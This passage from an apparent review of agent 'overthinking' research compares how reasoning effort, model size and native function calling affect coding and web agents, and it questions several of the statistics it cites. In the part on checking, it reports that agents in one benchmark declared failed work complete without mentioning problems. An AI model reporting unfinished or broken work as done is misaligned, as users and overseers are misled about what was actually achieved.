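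The method's reported cost is $800 for two low-effort runs of the benchmark, compared with $1,400 for one high-effort run, which solved 29.1%. The $800 is exactly twice the price of one low-effort run, so it seems to leave out the cost of having Claude read everything.

### Small models and reasoning models

Cuadron and colleagues compared two model families, Qwen2.5-Instruct and R1-Distill-Qwen, at 7B, 14B and 32B parameters. The R1-Distill-Qwen models are Qwen2.5 models that learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's output. In both families, smaller models had higher overthinking scores. The distilled models averaged 6.7 and the Qwen2.5-Instruct models averaged 5.0. The researchers suggest that small models struggle to understand what the environment returns, so they fall back on their own reasoning after repeated failures, but they say this needs further study.

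The gap in overthinking scores between models with and without reasoning training was widest at 32B and narrowed at smaller sizes. At 7B, a model without reasoning training scored almost as high as one with it. Small models therefore seem prone to overthinking whether or not they have learned to reason at length, and switching off thinking might not do much to prevent it.

Across the study, reasoning models had an average overthinking score of 3.5, about 57% higher than the 2.2 for other models, although the paper elsewhere says "nearly three times". These averages seem to leave out some small models, because three Qwen2.5 models averaging 5.0 can't belong to a group of nine with a mean of 2.2 and a standard deviation of 0.75.

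Two of the closest pairs had nearly the same scores. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, scored 2.28, and Qwen2.5-32B scored 2.31. DeepSeek-R1 scored about the same as DeepSeek-V3, the model it was built from. Cuadron and colleagues think R1 may not have scored higher than V3 because it is very large and had little reinforcement learning on software tasks. If they are right, the kind of training affects overthinking more than whether a model reasons.

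### What happens when the same model reasons more

Comparing o1 at high and low reasoning effort is more informative, because only the effort changed. Its overthinking score averaged 2.43 at high effort and 2.77 at low effort. In the paper's text, the low-effort score is described as 35% higher, but these averages differ by only about 14%.

Even the 14% figure is uncertain, because individual scores varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 3. If each setting covered the benchmark's 500 issues once and we treat the runs as separate samples, the 95% interval for the gap is about zero to 0.7 points. The paper reports the difference as significant, which could be right if it used a paired test or more runs. Either way, the scores show no sign that more reasoning increased overthinking. OpenAI also hides o1's reasoning, so the judge could see only its actions. The result is therefore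 evidence about quitting early and acting without feedback, but provides little evidence about endless planning.

*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026), a later study of eight large models, found that more reasoning went with more checking. The study used a model to label each step of the runs. On one software benchmark, all eight models ran more checks at their highest effort setting than at their lowest. On command-line tasks that Claude Sonnet 5 passed at both settings, it averaged 6.6 verification steps at the lowest and 12.3 at the highest. On those it failed at both, the averages were 4.3 and 5.5. Many of the extra checks therefore did not change whether the task was passed.

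Turning reasoning off could also lengthen a run. On tasks that GPT-5.6-luna solved at every setting, runs averaged 21.5 model calls with reasoning off and 5.4 at low effort. Thinking in the orchestrator also shortened runs in the revised GAIA study.

Higher effort usually raised success rates in tests of single models:

- In *SWE-Test* (2026), GLM-5.1 passed 25.0% of 60 trials at low effort, 28.3% at medium and 38.3% at high. In a version without feedback, it passed 6.7%, 3.3% and 18.3%.
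- In *GameASG-Bench* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Flash completed 7 of 47 game-development tasks at low effort, 19 at high and 18 at maximum.
- In *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), both Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 5 completed more tasks at higher effort.

The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports that more reasoning gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 combinations of model, agent program and benchmark. The abstract describes this as higher effort "reducing accuracy in the majority of runs", but the 21 include ties. In addition, 36 fair coin tosses would give at least 21 heads about 20% of the time, so the count is compatible with no overall effect.

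More effort can also make a model fail tasks it solved with less. When Sun and colleagues raised GPT-5.6-sol from its second-highest effort setting to its highest, it solved five command-line tasks it had previously failed, but failed eight it had previously solved. They ran each task only once per setting, and repeated runs on another benchmark suggested that chance alone could produce about as many reversals. They also tried starting at the lowest effort and retrying at the highest only if an external check failed. This did at least as well as always using the highest setting, partly because it gave the model two attempts. The method needs a reliable check, which GAIA-style questions rarely come with.

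None of these later tests used small models, so they can't show whether a 4B planner would also check its work more if it reasoned more.

### Native function calling

With native function calling, a model returns its tool calls separately from its text, in a structured format that its developer supports. Without native calling, the model writes the calls into its ordinary text, and the agent program has to find and parse them. When Cuadron and colleagues switched o1 to native calls at high reasoning effort, the share of issues it solved rose from 29.1% to 47.7%, and its overthinking score fell from 2.43 to 1.05.

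This 18.6-point gain is more than twice the 8.1 points o1 gained from higher reasoning effort, and it came without any reduction in thinking. A developer whose agent behaves badly with thinking on should therefore check the tool interface before blaming the reasoning.

It isn't clear how much of the gain came from function calling itself. On BFCL's multi-turn tasks, the same change raised o1's score only from 36% to 41%, and Cuadron and colleagues conclude that function calling can't fully explain the larger gain on software issues. The overthinking score may also have fallen partly because a structured interface makes it harder to add a second call before the first has run, which the judge would count as a rogue action. A model that writes calls as text can easily do this.

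*An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) also found that an agent's tools have large effects. When the researchers removed a 30B model's predefined tools, the share of its failed runs that went wrong at finding the right file rose from 56.3% to 76.6%. Removing its planning step raised the share to 73.8%. Another model judged where the runs went wrong, and the percentages cover only failed runs, so they don't show how many more runs failed.

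### Counts of agent failures

Other researchers have counted specific failures instead of giving each run a single score. The best-known count is in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), which analysed 1,642 runs of multi-agent systems. The most relevant later counts are in *IDE-Bench* (2026), which tests agents in a code editor; *Proof of Time* (2026), which has them judge scientific ideas; and *Agents' Last Exam* (2026).

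| Study | Percentages are shares of | Repetition or thrashing | Stopping too early | Missing or wrong checks | Wrong format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cemri and colleagues | Recorded failures | 15.7% | 6.2% | 17.3% | – |
| *IDE-Bench* | Failed runs | 28.2% | – | – | – |
| *Proof of Time* | Finished runs with wrong answers | – | 8.6% | – | 7.5% |
| *Agents' Last Exam* | Failures with a clear cause | – | 17% | – | 10% |

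A dash means that the study gives no comparable figure. Cemri and colleagues also found that 12.4% of failures were agents failing to recognise when they should stop. In *Proof of Time*, loops were the leading cause of unfinished runs, which the table leaves out. The studies define failures differently, so their percentages aren't comparable. The counts show that the failures in the small GAIA agents are common elsewhere, but they don't show that thinking makes them more common, because none of them separates runs with thinking from runs without it.

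A frequent behaviour isn't always harmful. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the categories of Cemri and colleagues to newer models and found that Gemini-3-Flash repeated steps in 71% of its successful runs and 59% of its failed ones.

Government AI institutes found something similar in their joint test, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, which used fixed rules instead of a judge to detect repetition. On cybersecurity tasks, one model made the same call at least three times in a row in 28.9% of runs, and the other did so in 12.4%. The first model also wrote nearly the same reasoning twice in a row in 55.3% of runs, against 3.6% for the second. Yet the more repetitive model scored higher on one of the two benchmarks, with 67.5% against 56.5%. The second model's main weakness was giving up, which it did in about 40% of its failed runs. The institutes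 didn't vary thinking modes, but on the same benchmark, a prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered the first model's score to 62.0% and the second's to 55.6%.

Poor checking is more closely linked to failure. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* analysed 1,634 logs and found that agents that took explicit steps to verify a result were 13% to 87% more likely to succeed, depending on the benchmark. This too is only a correlation, because stronger agents may check more often. Labels can also be too broad to be useful. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) found weak validation in 524 of 526 failures, but that label could fit almost any broken program, since better tests could have exposed the fault.

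An agent can run a check and still miss an error. In *Multi-step SWE*, agents reported the work as complete and mentioned no problem in 52% of failed steps. They typically stopped once the public tests or their own tests passed. On a web-layout task, for example, Claude Fable 5.1 passed every public test but positioned some elements incorrectly. Only 2 public tests covered that kind of layout, compared with 22 hidden tests. The judge in the overthinking study would have little reason to penalise such a run, since the agent consulted its environment.

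Smaller models seem more likely to skip the search. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) compared successful and failed runs of web agents on the same tasks. Among failed runs where the agent answered too soon, the missing step was a search in 10% to 16% of cases for the smaller models and 1% to 3% for the two stronger agents. The stronger agents more often stopped before reading the page properly.
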